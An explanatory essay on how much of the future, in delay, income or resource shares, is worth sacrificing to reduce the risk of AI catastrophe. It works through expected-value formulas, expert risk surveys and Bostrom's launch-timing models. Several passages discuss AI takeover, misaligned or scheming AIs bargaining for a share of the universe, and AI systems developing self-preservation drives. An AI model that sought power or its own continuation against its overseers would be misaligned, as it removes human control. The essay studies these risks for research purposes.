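# How much of the future to give up for a safer AI transition, and whether others would agree

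## What does it mean to give up part of the future for safer AI?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause human extinction or permanently take control of the future away from people. Most ways of making such an outcome less likely require people to wait for years, lose income, or give up a share of whatever comes afterwards. People can disagree about how much is worth giving up for safety.

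Suppose a society can either keep its whole future and face a 20% risk of catastrophe, or give up a tenth of its future and face a 10% risk. One way to compare the options is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the whole future is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0, keeping everything has an expected value of 0.80 (an 80% chance of 1), and giving up a tenth has an expected value of 0.81 (a 90% chance of 0.9) (own arithmetic). The sacrifice is slightly better here, but giving up somewhat more would be worse than refusing. A short formula gives the break-even share, the largest share one can give up and still do no worse than by refusing.

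*AI catastrophe* means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by advanced AI. Its probability is p without the bargain and q with it. In the example, p is 20% and q is 10%. A party gives up a share f of the future and keeps a share s.

In *Better Futures*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) sets up the problem in much the same way. He multiplies the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century by how good the future would then be, as a percentage of the best one humanity could feasibly reach. In his example, that chance is 80% and the future would be only 10% as good as it could be. Raising the 10% to 12.5% would then be worth as much as removing all the remaining risk. This also means that when the chance of avoiding such a loss is already high, a fairly modest drop in how good the future is can cancel the entire gain in safety.

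Setting the value of catastrophe at 0 is an assumption, and it is more natural for extinction than for loss of control. A future run by AI systems might still contain things of value, possibly including living people. The more such a future is worth, the less a society should give up to avoid it.

What "a tenth of the future" means depends on how the future is measured. Some writers measure it in the resources of the reachable universe, meaning everything that a civilisation starting from Earth could get to before cosmic expansion carries it out of range. In the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that goods and services are the wrong measure for a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), because in the long run only available matter, the speed of light and the expansion of the universe constrain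 it. *How to Make the Future Better*, a later essay in MacAskill's series, makes the related point that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and that even inside it there is roughly a billion times the energy that sunlight brings to Earth.

The Earth makes up almost none of the future on that measure. The measure assumes that somebody eventually settles space. It also counts resources rather than what they are used to achieve, so whether ten times the matter is ten times as good depends on what one values. A share can also be a share of *control*, such as votes in a body that decides how people use the resources.

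### Four ways of paying

The most familiar way to give up part of the future is delay, where developers wait or go more slowly and use the time to make their systems safer. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a more moderate pace in September 2026. During a delay, people go without whatever advanced AI would have brought in the meantime. If that includes cures for fatal diseases, some people will die waiting for them, a trade-off that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled.

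A society can also give up some of its income for safer AI. Suppose a government taxes the computing power that AI companies buy and spends the proceeds on safety research, and as a result average incomes are one per cent lower each year than they would otherwise be. The technology might still arrive on the same date, and nobody would have given up any control over it.

Another way to give up part of the future is to concede a share of it to other people. If two governments each fear that the other will build the decisive AI system and take everything, one could promise the other a fixed part of the resources beyond the solar system, whoever gets there, on condition that both proceed carefully. The fear has some basis. *How to Make the Future Better* describes how a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority by grabbing unowned resources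 in space, without military force. The recipient can still use the conceded resources, so how much the giver loses depends on how far their aims differ.

The strangest option is to give a share of the future to AI systems themselves. A misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of the people it is meant to serve, might prefer a good enough deal to a risky attempt at seizing power. *Risk-Averse AIs*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a system that would turn its resources into paperclips (a stock example of a goal worthless to humans). To keep it from rebelling, people would have to offer it more than half the resources of the universe. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, likewise allows that a capable misaligned AI might want a substantial fraction of control over the future. It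 concentrates on earlier, weaker systems, which have little chance of taking over alone and could help people stop more dangerous successors.

### Whose values, and which people

If a charity feeds hungry people at a fixed cost per meal, twice the money buys twice as many meals, and as long as people go hungry, the last meal matters as much as the first. With linear values, twice the resources are always worth twice as much, however much there already is. Other values are satiable, meaning that a small part of the available resources nearly fulfils them. A thirsty hiker, for example, badly needs the first litre of water, but after a few litres, more water adds nothing. Someone who wants good health, a pleasant home and time with friends could have all of it with a vanishingly small part of one galaxy.

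This changes the opening choice a great deal. For someone with linear values, the arithmetic applies and the choice is close. For someone with satiable values, losing a tenth of the future matters very little, so it is a fairly easy choice between a 20% risk and a 10% risk. The distinction also applies to AI systems. Forethought proposes that companies try to train AI systems for which each extra unit of resources is worth less than the one before. Such a system should have less reason to gamble on taking everything.

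People also differ about whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters only through its effects on particular people, which in this debate means people already alive. On an impersonal view, the lives of people who may or may not come to exist matter too, so the happiness of a possible third child can be a reason for parents to have that child. Extinction is terrible on either view because everyone now living would die, but on an impersonal view, the loss also includes all the lives that would have followed.

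How much each sacrifice matters therefore depends on which of the two views someone holds. A twenty-year delay could deprive a living person of everything they hoped to get from advanced AI, whereas losing a tenth of some distant galaxies would make practically no difference to them. Someone who cares about all future lives may think losing the galaxies is worse, because most of those lives would be there and a twenty-year delay is trivial compared with billions of years.

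In a comment on a discussion forum, MatthewJBar, who favours faster AI development, vows to fight regulations that would delay medical progress at the cost of billions of deaths. MatthewJBar concedes that the case for speed depends in large part on the risk being low, and reports a common reply that speed would be wrong *even at low risk*, because the number of potential future people outweighs everything else. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about a ten-year pause.

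### What one ought to give up, and what others would accept

The discussion so far concerns what one ought to give up. Others may not accept that bargain, and it can fail without their agreement even if the ethical reasoning behind it is sound.

Suppose a one-year pause looks worthwhile on these calculations, and a conscientious company pauses. Its rival carries on and finishes an equally dangerous system on schedule. The company that paused has lost a year of work and its place in the field, and the risk has barely changed. The mistake was in q, which was based on a fall in risk that one company couldn't achieve alone.

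Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of a rival, and politicians defend it in roughly these terms. The Trump administration has rejected calls for a slowdown, and Hendrix quotes the president's reason, which is that the United States leads China and "whoever wins AI, wins". That remark shows how a government in the lead thinks about restraint, but it isn't evidence of what China would do if the United States slowed down. Still, CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

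Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks that AI companies overstate the coordination problem and could simply stop on their own, according to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. He has a point if the company that stops is well ahead, since its rivals would need time to catch up, but one company's pause gains much less time when several developers are close together.

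The consent of voters and AI systems matters, as well as that of companies and governments. Voters may refuse the taxes. Both Forethought and Redwood Research warn that an AI system may refuse a share because it doesn't believe that people will hand it over. Redwood Research adds that people must then offer better terms to make up for this doubt. A voluntary deal has to lie inside the bargaining range, the set of divisions that every party prefers to having no agreement, and this set may be empty.

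### How large do researchers think the risk is?

The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its methods *FAQ*. Its general question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is very nearly AI catastrophe as defined above. In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that that year's 1,321 answers ranged from 0% to 70%, even without the most extreme tenth.

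AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account. With three wordings of the question pooled, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. The median doubled in a year while the mean rose much less. The doubling may overstate the change in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers and often choose 5 or 10.

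These surveys have weaknesses. Only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The answers also predate the events of 2025 and 2026.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. In mid-2024 they instead asked 4,260 researchers an open question about what one thing most worried them about AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11%, and only 3% named existential risk. 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. The objection to false precision seems right, but the 3% is consistent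 with the 10% estimate, since someone can put the chance of disaster at one in ten and still worry more, day to day, about misinformation.

People who work on AI safety tend to give higher estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). SMARTmania reports estimates of about 50% from Irving and 10% or more from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who finds his own figure absurdly high. Both spoke in a series of interviews whose makers found participants through their own contacts and admit that the sample is unrepresentative.

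Estimates of P(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, range from effectively zero, according to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99%, according to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts to find out why their views differ so much, and found two clusters of belief. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while others see it as an agent that will develop its own drives, such as self-preservation. The least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety concepts. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them. Field also recruited most of his safety researchers through a single fellowship, which may have skewed the results.

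Language models show little of this disagreement. When Kauk put the question to 241 of them, the middle 90% answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%. He thinks they are probably repeating their training data, including published expert polls, so their agreement adds no independent evidence.

Judging a bargain requires q, the risk that would remain after a given sacrifice, as well as p, but most of these surveys don't estimate q. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the closest estimates, which come from an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in May and June 2026. The institute asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. This event differs from AI catastrophe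 because it includes disasters far short of extinction and excludes a loss of control in which few people die. A forecast for a world where progress happens to be slow also doesn't show what would follow if governments deliberately slowed it. Still, the difference suggests that the experts think speed matters a lot, and accepting a delay to reduce risk makes sense only if they are right about that.

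## How large a share is a given cut in risk worth?

Once someone has settled on p and q, a line of algebra gives the break-even share. Suppose their values are linear and a catastrophe is worth nothing to them. Refusing the bargain has an expected value of 1 − p, the chance of keeping the whole future. Accepting it has an expected value of (1 − q)(1 − f), which is a better chance of keeping a smaller future. At the break-even share the two are equal, so:

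f = (p − q) / (1 − q)

Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth at most 11.1% of the future, so giving up a tenth was slightly better in the opening example. Cutting it from 50% to 5% is worth 47.4%, and from 10% to 9% only 1.1% (own arithmetic). People with linear values should make a large sacrifice only if it greatly reduces the risk.

The share of the future worth giving up for a cut in risk depends on the chance of survival as well as on the number of percentage points. Cuts from 90% to 80% and from 20% to 10% are both ten points, but the first doubles the chance of survival and so is worth half the future. Even removing the risk completely would be worth no more than p, the initial risk, so someone with linear values who accepts the median AI researcher's estimate of 10% should never give up more than a tenth of the future (own arithmetic).

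### When a small part of the future is nearly enough

Someone with satiable values who gives up half the future loses much less than half of what they care about. To allow for this, let v(s) be the value of keeping a share s, with the whole future still worth 1. The break-even condition becomes (1 − q) × v(s) = 1 − p.

One example is v(s) = s^0.1, under which half the future is worth 93% as much as the whole and a hundredth is worth 63%. The break-even share to keep is then s = ((1 − p)/(1 − q))^10. For a cut in risk from 20% to 10%, this is (0.8/0.9)^10, or about 0.31, so a person with this function could give up about 69% of the future and be no worse off (own arithmetic).

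That is still quite a mild kind of satiability. Someone more easily satisfied might get half of all the value they could ever want from a millionth of the future, with each further bit adding less. They could give up all but eight millionths of the future to halve a 20% risk and be no worse off (own arithmetic). The size of the share hardly matters to such a person, so nearly any real cut in risk justifies accepting a smaller one.

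### If a catastrophe leaves something behind

If AI systems took over, the future might keep some of its value. Call the fraction it keeps c. Refusing the bargain is then worth (1 − p) + pc and accepting it is worth (1 − q)(1 − f) + qc, which gives:

f = (p − q)(1 − c) / (1 − q)

At c = 0.2, the break-even share in the first case falls from 11.1% to 8.9%. If a future under AI control were exactly as good as one under human control, c would be 1 and no sacrifice would be worthwhile. An AI-controlled future full of suffering would make c negative, and at c = −1 the break-even share doubles from 11.1% to 22.2% (own arithmetic).

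| Cut in risk | Linear values | Linear values, c = 0.2 | Satiable values, v(s) = s^0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 69.2% |
| 50% to 5% | 47.4% | 37.9% | 99.8% |
| 10% to 9% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 10.5% |

*Largest share worth giving up (own arithmetic).*

People disagree sharply about c. Those who think it is high point out that an asteroid would leave nothing behind, whereas AI systems that replaced humanity could build a civilisation. If those systems were conscious and their lives went well, an impersonal view gives no obvious reason to value those lives less than human ones. The systems would also have learned from a vast amount of human writing, and might have picked up some human values from it. On this way of thinking, losing control to AI is a bit like one generation replacing another.

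Those who think c is low argue that a takeover would be evidence that the AI systems' designers had failed, since they presumably tried to give the systems acceptable aims. The systems might use billions of galaxies to pursue something like a company's profit target. They might not be conscious, in which case it's unclear whether anyone would exist to benefit. And people who stay in control can still hand it over to AI systems later, once they know what those systems are like. That last argument seems the strongest, because it works even for someone who has no idea what AI systems will value.

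Because c is a ratio, it also depends on how good the human future would be. Suppose AI systems would achieve 2% of the best feasible future. If people would have achieved 50%, c is 0.04 and barely affects the share worth giving up. If people would have achieved only 10%, c is 0.2 (own arithmetic). So the less we expect humanity to achieve with the future, the smaller the share worth giving up to keep it. On a person-affecting view, c depends mostly on what happens to people now alive, and could be high if they live comfortably without being in charge.

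Aliens could also use what humanity leaves behind. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives about a 50% chance that they would settle this part of the universe if no life from Earth did. Suppose they would use half the resources, and use them as well as people would, but that the two civilisations would split that half evenly if both existed. If AI killed everyone and then stopped, aliens would get the whole half, and the break-even share in the first case would fall to 7.4%. If worthless AI systems spread through space in humanity's place, aliens would get no more than they would alongside people, and the break-even share would stay at 11.1% (own arithmetic).

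### Survival multiplied by flourishing

MacAskill's calculation multiplies two factors, which Forethought calls survival (the chance of avoiding a near-total loss) and flourishing (how good the future would then be). A loss is near-total if it leaves the future's value within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Forethought allows this margin because a misaligned takeover would probably not be worth exactly nothing. Forethought notes that this approximation also assumes that nearly all value lies in the far future and that nobody today can change the risk in later centuries.

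An extra percentage point of flourishing is worth eight times as much as an extra point of survival when survival is at 80% and flourishing at 10%, but only 1.3 times as much when survival is at 65% and flourishing at 50%.

A bargain raises the chance of survival from 1 − p to 1 − q and multiplies flourishing by 1 − f. The original level of flourishing cancels out, so the break-even share for the first case, halving a 20% risk, is 11.1% whether the future would have been 10% or 90% as good as possible. But if flourishing starts at 10%, a fall of only 1.1 percentage points, to 8.9%, uses up the whole benefit (own arithmetic). A safety agreement that also left power in fewer hands could easily do that much damage.

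The calculation is less favourable still if dangerous worlds are also badly run. Forethought imagines two equally likely worlds. In the well-run world, flourishing is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%; in the badly run world, flourishing is 1% and the risk is 38%. Average flourishing is still 10% and average risk is still 20%, but an averted catastrophe would probably have happened in the badly run world, where there was less to save. If a bargain halves the risk in both worlds, the break-even share is only 1.9%, compared with 11.1% when risk and flourishing are unrelated (own arithmetic).

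Forethought also gives an opposing argument. If a given amount of computation can achieve far more than people now think, AI will be more dangerous and a good future more valuable, so the dangerous worlds would be the ones most worth saving. Forethought finds this argument less convincing but calls the matter debatable.

### Which ethical views are satiable?

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that few ethical views are satiable, even though a peaceful and prosperous civilisation in one solar system sounds like most of what anyone could hope for. They measure the value of a future with a gamble. A future is worth 0.8 if having it for certain is exactly as good as an 80% chance of the best feasible future and a 20% chance of extinction. People can use the same test to find their own v(s).

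On a linear view, a wonderful civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. On this view, a 0.001% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed good life for humanity in the solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think the best use of a given amount of matter probably produces far more value than almost any other use, so achieving most of the possible value would require people to put nearly all the available matter to nearly the same use. Someone with a linear view should therefore expect to lose almost all the value of any share that goes to people with different aims.

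The obvious way to make a view satiable is to cap value, but the effect depends on what the cap applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, including any aliens, humanity's contribution is too small to come near the cap, and the view is linear in practice. If it applies only to the difference humanity makes, one solar system might be enough to get most of the way to the cap.

Someone who holds such a view still has to weigh good things against bad ones. Suppose they treat the two symmetrically but add them up separately, with a ceiling on each total. If a civilisation fills all 10²² reachable stars and one part in 10²² of it is bad, it contains one star system's worth of bad things, which is enough to remove half of the achievable value. They could then accept giving away most of the universe, but only to a recipient who would cause practically no suffering there.

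A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying a low ceiling is easy to satisfy, but it has a strange consequence. If a future had millions of galaxies of misery and just enough happiness elsewhere to cancel them out, adding one pleasant solar system would turn it from no better than extinction to nearly ideal. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that satiable moral views are probably wrong. Their argument is about what is good impartially, so people's hopes for their own lives can still be satiable.

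Someone unsure which view is right could average them. With equal weight on linear values and on s^0.1, the break-even share for the first case is about 20%, much closer to the linear 11% than to the satiable 69% (own arithmetic). This assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on both views, which is a questionable way to compare them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a choice between a cautious option and an ambitious one to show how much the result depends on how we compare the views. The cautious option gives a 90% chance of a good but modest future, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Averaging as above strongly favours the cautious option. Scaling the views so that each has the same amount at stake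 overall makes the options nearly equal, and comparing the views in pairs makes the ambitious option far better. MacAskill and Moorhouse draw no firm conclusion, but think that linear views should probably count for more when every option is better than extinction.

### A view on which variety matters

MacAskill has since proposed a ceiling and given a reason for it in a Forethought draft, *The Saturation View* (2026). He starts from the idea that a world of many different excellent lives is better than one with the same number of copies of the best life. He compares the possible kinds of experience to points on a colour wheel, each with a small light above it. Every good experience sends current to the light at its own point and to those nearby. Each light brightens more slowly as its current rises, and it cannot exceed a maximum brightness. The value of a world is the total brightness from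 good experiences minus the total from bad ones, so the thousandth near-copy of some joy adds less than the first, and there is a limit to how good a world can be.

Because of this limit, the view does not imply that we should give up a good outcome for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. A guaranteed good outcome is better than a gamble that yields nothing if it fails whenever the chance of winning is less than the value of the guaranteed outcome divided by the maximum possible value.

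How much someone with this view should give up depends on how bright the wheel would be. In a simplified version, a light with a current of x has a brightness of x/(x + 1). If the whole future would supply every light with a current of 99, each would reach 99% of full brightness, and halving a 20% risk would justify giving up to about 93% of the resources. If each light would get a current of only 0.01, halving the risk would justify giving up to about 11%, as it would for linear values (own arithmetic). Both figures assume that giving up resources dims every light equally. Losing all the lives of one particular kind would do more harm than spreading the same loss evenly.

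Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Forethought suggests that getting near the limit might take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, and that value may grow almost in proportion to numbers until there are a great many near-copies. So the view may be close to linear over much of the range that matters.

The view's worst problem is how it handles suffering. If bad experiences also saturate, then in a world that already contains enough of some kind of suffering, adding a vast amount more could be acceptable for the sake of one barely good life. MacAskill considers such cases the strongest argument against his view. If bad experiences don't saturate, the view can require almost any sacrifice to avoid a tiny chance of even more suffering.

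### If the danger never ends

The discussion so far has treated AI catastrophe as a one-time risk. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that if risk stays high, getting through one century safely is worth much less than people suppose. His simplest model, which comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, gives every century the same value and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected future is then worth (1 − r)/r centuries, which is four centuries at a risk of 20% and nearly a thousand at 0.1%.

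In this model, halving the present century's risk is worth half a century whatever the risk is, because a higher risk means there is more danger to remove but also makes a civilisation that survives this century more likely to perish soon afterwards. If later centuries are more valuable, the cut is worth more, especially when risk is low. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from the present, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries at a risk of 20%, and 49,950 at 0.2%. If value doesn't grow and the risk is 20%, even cutting the risk by a tenth in *every* future century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

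This is a serious objection to giving up things people could enjoy now, but it does not change the break-even share. If the risk is 20% in every century, halving it in this one raises the expected future from 4 centuries to 4.5. If the risk drops to 0.1% after this century, the same cut raises the expected future from 800 centuries to 900. The second gain is 200 times as large, but each gain is a ninth of the new total, so the break-even share is 11.1% in both cases (own arithmetic). The share stays the same because continuing risk reduces the value of what is given up in the same proportion as the value of the future being protected.

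High risk in later centuries can mean that people lose little expected value by giving up the distant future, because that future would probably never have happened. With a risk of 20% in every later century and no growth in value, they could give up everything after the tenth century in exchange for halving this century's risk and still come out slightly ahead (own arithmetic).

Lost income and years of delay are different, because people bear them now. For these, it matters whether risk will eventually fall to a low level and stay there, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. According to a summary by Riley Harris, he considers three reasons to believe it: people may become wiser, richer societies may spend more on safety, and humanity may spread to other planets. He finds none of them convincing, and notes that other planets would offer little protection from misaligned AI.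 Readers of the summary complained that the paper discusses advanced AI only in a footnote, although AI is the main reason many people expect lasting safety. An earlier version, Thorstad (2022), likewise claims only that the arguments that don't appeal to AI are too weak.

A forum reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, considers the missing case. Nuclear war could happen in any year, but people may have to survive the danger from superintelligent AI only once, and a benign superintelligence might then remove the other dangers. The reply estimates a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, and treats that as enough.

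Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% per century for good, and otherwise it stays at 20%. Halving this century's risk is then worth about ten centuries, twenty times as much as before. If the chance of lasting safety is 0.5%, the same cut is worth only about one century (own arithmetic). When a reader asked why the figure was 5% and not 0.5%, the author could offer only a subjective judgement. The reply shows that Thorstad's conclusion is fragile, but its own conclusion depends on that judgement.

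### Can anyone give away part of the future?

It may seem absurd to put a value on a share of the future when nobody owns other galaxies and no government can be sure of binding the people alive in a thousand years.

People may end up dividing the future anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse say the first wave of space settlement could capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available, because a settled solar system may be easier to defend than to attack. If AI sets off an industrial explosion, settlement could begin within years or decades. An early agreement about shares would then decide who controls most of the future, even if no one had the right to make it.

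That doesn't make every division fair. If resources go to whoever arrives first, very few people may end up with nearly everything. If everyone alive gets an equal share and can't easily trade it, much of it may go to people who waste it or use it to do harm. Some environmentalists would rather leave most of the universe untouched. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that any allocation will look catastrophic from some moral point of view.

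The worry about binding later generations is more serious, and it affects how much a giver could promise. If the recipient has only an even chance of ever getting the promised share, a giver with linear values loses half as much on average and could promise 22.2% instead of 11.1% (own arithmetic). But the recipient can also see that the promise might not be kept, and a promise that nobody trusts may not reduce the risk at all. A further problem is what each party would demand in return for cooperating.

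### What individuals say they would give up

Many well-known people have published their probability of AI catastrophe, but it is very hard to find one who has said, in an interview or a forum post, what share of the future they would give up to reduce it. To name a share, they would have to decide what the future is worth and to whom, as well as forecast the risk.

MacAskill comes fairly close, since he says the 80% and 10% in his example are near his own views. By my calculation, those figures imply that removing all the risk would be worth at most about a fifth of the future's value. But he uses them to argue for making the future better and doesn't present them as a trade he would accept.

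Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimates the risk with and without a delay, but doesn't say what share of the future he would give up to reduce it. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he says that under current conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people. His team proposes a US-China agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe under that agreement at roughly 15%.

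If p is 50% and q is 15%, the break-even share is 41% for linear values and more than 99% for s^0.1 (own arithmetic). These figures are rough because "more likely than not" could mean much more than 50% and the two probabilities may not describe quite the same event. The main sacrifice in Kokotajlo's plan is years of delay. The plan would also let other companies and countries catch up with the leaders, who would lose some control over what comes next, but he doesn't say how much control they should be willing to lose.

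## How long a delay is worth accepting?

How much would be lost by a delay like the one in Kokotajlo's plan depends on whose lives count. Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) makes the impersonal case for waiting. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years in settling space. On this argument, each year of delay leaves the energy of stars unused, and a vast number of people who could have lived never do. But galaxies last for billions of years, and 10 million years is only 1% of a billion. Any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, whereas a civilisation that destroys itself never settles space at all.

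Cosmic expansion gives another way to estimate how much of the future is lost with each year of delay. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the edge of the reachable universe is about 16.5 billion light-years away and comes about one light-year closer each year, in today's distances. The volume within reach therefore shrinks by about one part in 5.5 billion a year, or three to four galaxies out of 20 billion. A ten-year delay would give up less than two billionths of the future. For someone who values the future in proportion to the volume within reach and cares about nothing else, halving a 20% risk would justify waiting more than 600 million years (own arithmetic).

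Neither figure includes what could go wrong during the wait. If nuclear war, engineered pandemics and similar threats carry even a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe per decade, a ten-year delay loses a thousandth of the future in expectation, about half a million times as much as the lost galaxies. On an impersonal view, then, almost all the expected loss from delay comes from these risks. At that level of risk, another decade is worth accepting if it reduces the risk from AI by roughly 0.1 percentage points or more (own arithmetic). That is a small reduction, but the required reduction would be much larger if a long pause made war or political collapse more likely.

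### Counting only people now alive

More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) returned to the question from a person-affecting view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and reached a very different answer. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die of their illness, and objects to the comparison with Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically.

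In his first model, the only choices are to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, so people live another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If the risk of that is x, launching gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%.

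The limit is so high because the 1,400 years people could expect to live with superintelligence are 35 times the 40 they could expect without it. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33% (own arithmetic). Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative because it leaves out further progress against accidents and infectious disease, as well as stranger possibilities such as copying minds onto computers.

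### When waiting makes the launch safer

Developers can also wait and work on safety, so the next model asks for the best launch date. People die at a constant rate m₀ of 2.5% a year (one in 40) until launch and at a rate m₁ of about 0.07% afterwards. Safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate of decline r. Waiting one more year makes success more likely, but fewer of the people now alive will be there to enjoy it. These two effects balance when the risk has fallen to:

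(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If the risk starts below this level, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. If it starts at a higher level p, the best delay is (1/r) × ln(p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)).

| Remaining risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches | Best delay from 20% | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 18 years |
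| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

*Best launch dates in Bostrom's basic timing model (own arithmetic from his formula).*

A short delay is best when safety work is very fast, because the work is soon done, and often when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The longest delays are worth accepting only when safety work moves at a moderate speed and the risk starts high.

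The table also shows that the risk can still be high at the "best" time to launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth of its remaining value each year, the best time in the model is after nine years, when a launch would still have a 32% chance of killing everyone. People alive today would then live about 774 more years on average. Waiting 40 years would cut the risk to 6%, but 63% of them would have died by then, and the average would be only about 507 years (own arithmetic).

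If success brings an extremely long life, a delay costs people now alive a share of their collective future, because some of them die before the launch. Halving a 20% risk is worth a delay as long as fewer than about 11% of them die while they wait. This limit is similar to the break-even share in the previous section.

How long that takes depends on the death rate, and the one in Bostrom's model makes short delays look worse than they are. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75% of the world's population a year, less than a third of the model's 2.5%. A constant 2.5% gets the average remaining lifespan right, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. At that rate, 11% of people die in a little under five years, compared with about 15 years at today's actual rate (own arithmetic).

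The correction matters most for moderate risks. If a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months with Bostrom's death rate and about 11 years with the current one (own arithmetic). The second figure is somewhat too high, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Still, even someone who cares only about people now alive could reasonably want a delay of several years where Bostrom's basic model gives almost none.

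### Impatience, better lives and the worst off

Some people care less about what happens to them in the distant future. When Bostrom discounts each later year of life by 3%, the best launch dates come later. Discounting shrinks 1,400 years of life to the equivalent of about 33 but 40 years only to 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice what people already have. In the launch-or-never model, discounting alone cuts the highest tolerable risk from 97% to 44%. In the timing model, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year goes from eight months to 2.6 years (own arithmetic).

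People may also value the thousandth extra year less than the first. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or ends it immediately. He represents this with a curve from health economics, which makes the best choice more cautious without changing the general picture. But the curve is mild, and on its own it lowers the launch-or-never limit only from 97% to about 93%. For someone whose desire for more life levels off as quickly as s^0.1 did for resources, the limit is about 30% (own arithmetic). I don't know how to choose between these curves from people's behaviour, because nobody has had to decide between 40 years and 1,400.

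Life after a successful launch might also be better, and Bostrom finds that this favours launching earlier, though only up to a limit. With 3% discounting and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, immediate launch is best at any risk below 15%. This threshold rises to 25% if life afterwards is twice as good, but never exceeds 34%, however much better life becomes (own arithmetic). Once the gain is large enough, only the chance of getting it matters, and a short delay can still improve that chance. A large gain in quality also reverses the effect of impatience, since an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

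People who are old, ill, poor or miserable have the most to gain from an early launch, because they have less to lose and many of them can't wait for better odds. If a society gives extra weight to its worst-off members, as many ethical theories recommend, the best launch date moves earlier. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger, so their youth is not a reason to wait.

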